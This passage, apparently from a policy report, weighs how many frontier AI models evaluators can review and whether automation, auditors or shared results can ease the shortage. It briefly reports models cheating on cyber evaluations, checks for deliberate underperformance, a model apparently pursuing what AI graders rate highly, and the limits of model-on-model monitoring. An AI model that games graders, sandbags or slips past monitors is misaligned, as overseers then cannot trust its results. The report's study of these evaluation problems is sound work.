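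A release rule would not stop developers from using models internally while they await release, and these models can also do harm there, as in the Hugging Face break-in. A long queue could increase this danger by keeping the strongest models inside companies for longer. To address it, the rule would also have to apply to internal use or training. Developers have sometimes stopped voluntarily at that stage. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was pausing some model development, partly to make sure it could monitor the models (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

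Developers would probably respond by submitting fewer models. A company that releases a new flagship every 11 weeks has little reason to keep one in a 40-week queue when it will soon be replaced. Fewer submissions would shorten the queue, but each model submitted would be a bigger step up from the last, and users would have had less time to discover problems with intermediate versions.

Developers would wait much less if the rule covered only a few models. If six of the 20 were at the frontier and arrived two weeks apart, the five reviewers could evaluate each as it came, and no developer would wait more than two weeks. If three arrived together, their developers would wait two, four and six weeks. But the other 14 models would get no review, so someone would first have to decide which six were at the frontier, using compute and benchmarks, which can miss a specialised model.

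Developers can also release a model in stages. OpenAI first gave a small group of trusted partners a limited preview of GPT-5.6, at the US government's request, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The full *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed 13 days later. A preview lets some people benefit while reviewers work, and exposes far fewer people to any problems the reviewers have not yet found. It suits closed models better than open ones, because any partner that receives an open model's files can copy them.

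## Can automation or outside auditors ease the shortage?

Evaluators could complete more reviews if each one took less staff time or if other people did some of the work. Software can save some staff time, and private auditors, temporary recruits and foreign institutes could add people.

### The slowest stage

An evaluation has five stages. The weeks shown for each stage below are invented, but they add up to the ten reviewer-weeks that a full evaluation took in the earlier illustration, where 60 reviewer-weeks were enough for six full evaluations.

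| Stage | Work | Reviewer-weeks | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Choose a danger and build a test for it | 3 | Most of it |
| Running | Let the model attempt the tasks | 1 | Setting up, and fixing breakdowns |
| Grading | Judge whether each attempt succeeded | 1.5 | Work that software cannot check |
| Interpretation | Work out what the results mean outside the test | 4 | Most of it |
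| Decision | Release, restrict or retest | 0.5 | All of it |

Automating all the running and grading would save 2.5 weeks per evaluation, so the same 60 weeks would cover eight models. Automating everything except interpretation would leave four weeks per evaluation and cover 15 models, or 2.5 times as many. However fast the other stages became, output could not rise further. In general,

output multiple = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s),

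where f is the share of the work that automation speeds up and s is how many times faster that work becomes. With f at 0.6, making the work ten times faster multiplies output by 2.2, and making it a hundred times faster multiplies it by just under 2.5. If people also kept the decision, the limit would be 10/4.5, or 2.2.

Even this assumes that staff can switch between stages. Suppose the 60 weeks come from five people, and only two of them can interpret results. Those two supply 24 weeks, enough for six evaluations, so automating the other stages would not allow any more evaluations until their colleagues learned to interpret results.

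In the rough estimate for Europe, demand was 1,520 reviewer-weeks a year and capacity 880. Closing that gap would require cutting reviewer time by about 42 per cent. Running and grading make up only 25 per cent of the invented evaluation, so automation would also have to take over a good part of design or interpretation.

### A $168 run and a five-month test

Even very hard tests can be cheap to run. On 1 December 2026 the UK institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which would cost about $2,000 in total at the median price, roughly a week's pay for a tester earning $100,000 a year.

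Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute took five months to build the network. A US security company helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Even one person working for five months would use about 21 reviewer-weeks. That is less than two weeks per model if the network is used to test a dozen models, but seven if it is used only for the three in the institute's report. The institute had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the test. Faster progress means fewer models are tested before a network is solved, so the design time per evaluation rises even while the cost of running each one falls.

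The test is still useful for comparing the two models that solved it, because they differ in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. But if a model always passes, the test cannot measure how much harder a task that model could manage.

The results also took work to interpret. An error in the network's router had let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The institute had switched off one Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation, and nobody was defending the network. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He said the newest models could perhaps already break into some British company networks unaided, a judgement he based partly on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, which running the test for longer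 would not reveal. The institute now has more design work to do, as it plans to strengthen the network's isolation and test models from both outside and inside, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

Software can help with some of the reading. The median run used 73.1 million tokens. Much of that may be the model rereading its own earlier text, but if only 2 per cent was new, the new text would come to about 1.1 million words, which would take a person 73 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The AI Security Institute has released a tool called Transect that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate and check their interpretation against the record. Another of its tools, optstop, ends tests once the estimates are precise enough. Transect is probably more useful for a short-staffed evaluator, because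 optstop mainly saves computing.

### Designing tests and spotting what matters

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so a harder test needs more human work before any model attempts it. For example, if three people try each of 50 one-hour tasks, the work totals 150 hours, or about four weeks for one person. If each task takes 25 hours, the total is 3,750 hours, or nearly two years.

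The new tasks may not stay useful for long either. The length of task that models could complete had been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it grows eightfold in a year.

METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One organisation's judgement of one set of designs is limited evidence, but for now it gives evaluators no reason to plan on fewer designers. A model that cannot invent a good test may still save its designer days of programming.

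Epoch AI's evidence is more relevant to interpretation. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six recent models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent. On research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work.

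A reviewer still has to find out what is missing from a draft that meets 82 per cent of the standard, so the draft saves less than 82 per cent of the reviewer's time. If checking and repairing a model's draft took three weeks and writing the analysis from scratch took four, the limit on output would rise from 2.5 times to 3.3 times. If the draft omitted the one finding that mattered, a reviewer who only skimmed the draft could clear a dangerous model.

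Realistic tests of this kind are slow, so evaluators should expect to spend more time on each model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports, about an earlier round, that evaluating models on real work takes more effort than most standard benchmarks do.

### When models grade models

Software can do some grading without human judgement. In the UK's simulated network, for example, a model succeeded if it recovered a scrambled form of an administrator's password. Someone may still need to check how the model did it, since the institute reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

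Open-ended work is harder to grade. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes freelance projects, such as floor plans and animations, at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the index's human judges with an AI judge. The developers tuned the AI judge to match human verdicts on four older models, then tested it on two newer ones. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3 per cent. It passed 18.8 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's projects, while human judges passed 8.3 per cent.

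The automated judge still put the models in nearly the right order, so it might be good enough for screening. It failed partly because, like the models it was judging, it was bad at using professional design software. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a malformed 3D model alongside a good-looking picture from an image generator. A judge that never opened the 3D file would not notice that the model was malformed.

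A lenient grader is more dangerous when it grades a model's safeguards than when it grades the model's ability to hack. Overrating the safeguards may lead evaluators to approve an unsafe model, while overrating the hacking ability wastes their time on a false alarm.

Grading by a similar model adds the risk of shared mistakes. Two graders that each miss 10 per cent of failures would both miss only 1 per cent if their errors were independent, but two copies of one model may miss the same 10 per cent. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is only a commentator's impression, but evaluators would most want to rule out that behaviour. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model monitored another for signs that it was pursuing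 a task it had not been given. Detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models, and an evaluator testing the strongest model available has no stronger one to monitor it.

Automation has helped with the hardest stage in some cases. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, AI review of the model's reasoning helped establish that it was probably not underperforming on purpose and caught many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends automating audit procedures wherever feasible, partly because evaluators can apply an automated check consistently and repeat it as systems change.

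Evaluators can also measure a model grader's errors by checking a random sample of its grades, as tax agencies do with their risk scores. Suppose a model grades 1,000 attempts and passes 180. People regrade a random 60 of the passes and 40 of the 820 fails. If they confirm 20 of the passes and all 40 fails, the best estimate is 60 real successes, a third of the model's count. Regrading these 100 attempts takes a tenth of the human work of grading all 1,000. However, a few per cent of the unchecked fails could still be wrong.

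### Auditors from the private sector

Developers already test their own models, so outside auditors could check that work instead of repeating it. If a check took six reviewer-weeks and a full evaluation took 24, checking fifty models would take 300 reviewer-weeks instead of 1,200. But an auditor who only checks the developer's tests may miss dangers that the developer didn't test for.

A serious check can still be slow. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data to assess how much the company's AI research was speeding up, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. At that pace, one team could examine fewer than five companies a year. METR got more information than it had expected, but in the public report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most convincing. Readers must therefore take much of METR's conclusion on trust, which makes the auditor's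 independence more important.

Payment is the obvious threat to that independence, because an auditor has a reason to be lenient if the client can hire someone else next year. METR avoids this problem by relying mainly on philanthropy. It takes free computing credits from the big AI companies but no money, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. METR's income therefore doesn't depend on its findings, though losing the credits could still hurt it, and donors may not want to fund a whole industry of auditors.

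In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a way to pay auditors without letting developers choose them. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditing firms against minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay fees to fund the accredited auditors, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit. Strict auditors would then have less fear of losing work. Depending on how it made the assignments, the clearinghouse could also keep auditors from concentrating on the developers that pay best.

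Because the fee is opt-in, a developer with something to hide could stay out. Careful developers would opt in, and the scarce auditors would spend their time on the companies that needed them least. Political pressure is another problem. The federation wants private auditors to do the audits under government oversight because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and whoever controlled it could influence which auditor went where.

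*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes more safeguards. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, standard contracts would stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and people moving between AI companies and auditors would have to wait before starting. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees US accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The paper argues that AI companies can safely open their records because companies already share secrets with financial auditors and security testers under strict terms. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well, but their employers might gain from more of it.

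Rapid growth could lower the quality of audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, and it suggests tiered certificates with endorsements for specialities. The endorsements would show clients that a cybersecurity auditor has no training in biology, for example, but they would not produce experienced auditors. Suppose 20 experts each spend half their time for a year training one newcomer, and each newcomer does a quarter of an expert's work. Output falls that year from 20 experts' worth to 15, then rises to 40 once the newcomers are trained. If the new firms instead hire auditors from government institutes, total output does not rise.

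### Borrowed staff and shared results

Short government postings, the "tours of duty" that Kratsios wants, would bring in people who would not accept public pay for a whole career, but they would also increase turnover. If a specialist needs six months to become useful, the government loses half of a one-year posting and a quarter of a two-year one. To keep 20 positions filled with two-year postings, it would have to recruit ten people a year.

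A specialist on loan may also have to evaluate a former employer or a company they hope to join. The waiting periods that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes for auditors would reduce that conflict of interest. But a new flagship model can appear within 11 weeks, so much of the inside knowledge that made a specialist useful may be out of date after a year's wait.

National institutes could save reviewer time by sharing results, without hiring anyone new. Suppose three institutes each spend 24 reviewer-weeks on the same model, for a total of 72. If one did the full evaluation and the other two each spent four reviewer-weeks checking it, the total would fall to 32.

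Britain and the United States agreed in 2024 to test models jointly and to share access, findings and staff. They have since evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Kimi K3 together. The UK institute also made an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and issued a joint statement with Germany in June. In July an international network of such institutes met in Seoul to keep working on best practice in evaluation. Common methods matter because one institute cannot easily use another's result if the other ran its tests with much less computing power.

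When governments rely on one institute's results, they also inherit its mistakes. If the UK institute had not noticed its router error, every government relying on the Zero Energy result would have believed that the models had started with less access than they did. A second institute with its own test might have got a different answer and asked why. The institutes could share most results but repeat a few tests, chosen at random or because a mistake in them would do the most harm. Sharing also depends on political goodwill, which the UK institute temporarily lacked when the White House asked developers to hold models back from it.

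### From $10 million to $100 million

Most of these options need money. The US centre's regular budget is $10 million a year, and the proposals in Congress would raise it to $20 million or $100 million. Suppose all the new money goes to extra testers, who each cost $250,000 a year, including equipment and computing, and spend 22 weeks a year on tests. The cost per tester and the assumption that all the money goes to testers are guesses.

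| Annual budget | Extra testers | Extra reviewer-weeks | Extra full evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 40 | 880 | 36 |
| $100 million | 360 | 7,920 | 330 |

The smaller increase would cover more than half of the 1,520 reviewer-weeks a year estimated earlier, and the larger one would provide five times that number. The 69 people needed to test every model would cost around $17 million a year at this price. Finding testers therefore looks harder than funding them. The larger budget would be slightly above the UK institute's current £66 million, but 360 extra testers would outnumber the institute's entire staff in 2025.

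Still, $100 million isn't necessarily excessive, because tests could need far more than 24 reviewer-weeks as models improve, and the centre also has to write standards, build new tests and keep dangerous ones secure. Obernolte offered a $100 million amendment to his bill (H.R. 9363) to reflect the centre's extra work, but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it, according to FedScoop.

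The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, but it still needed votes in the full House and the Senate when Kratsios testified in July. If it has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to start again. Even if H.R. 9363 becomes law, the centre will get the $20 million only if Congress also includes the money in a spending bill.
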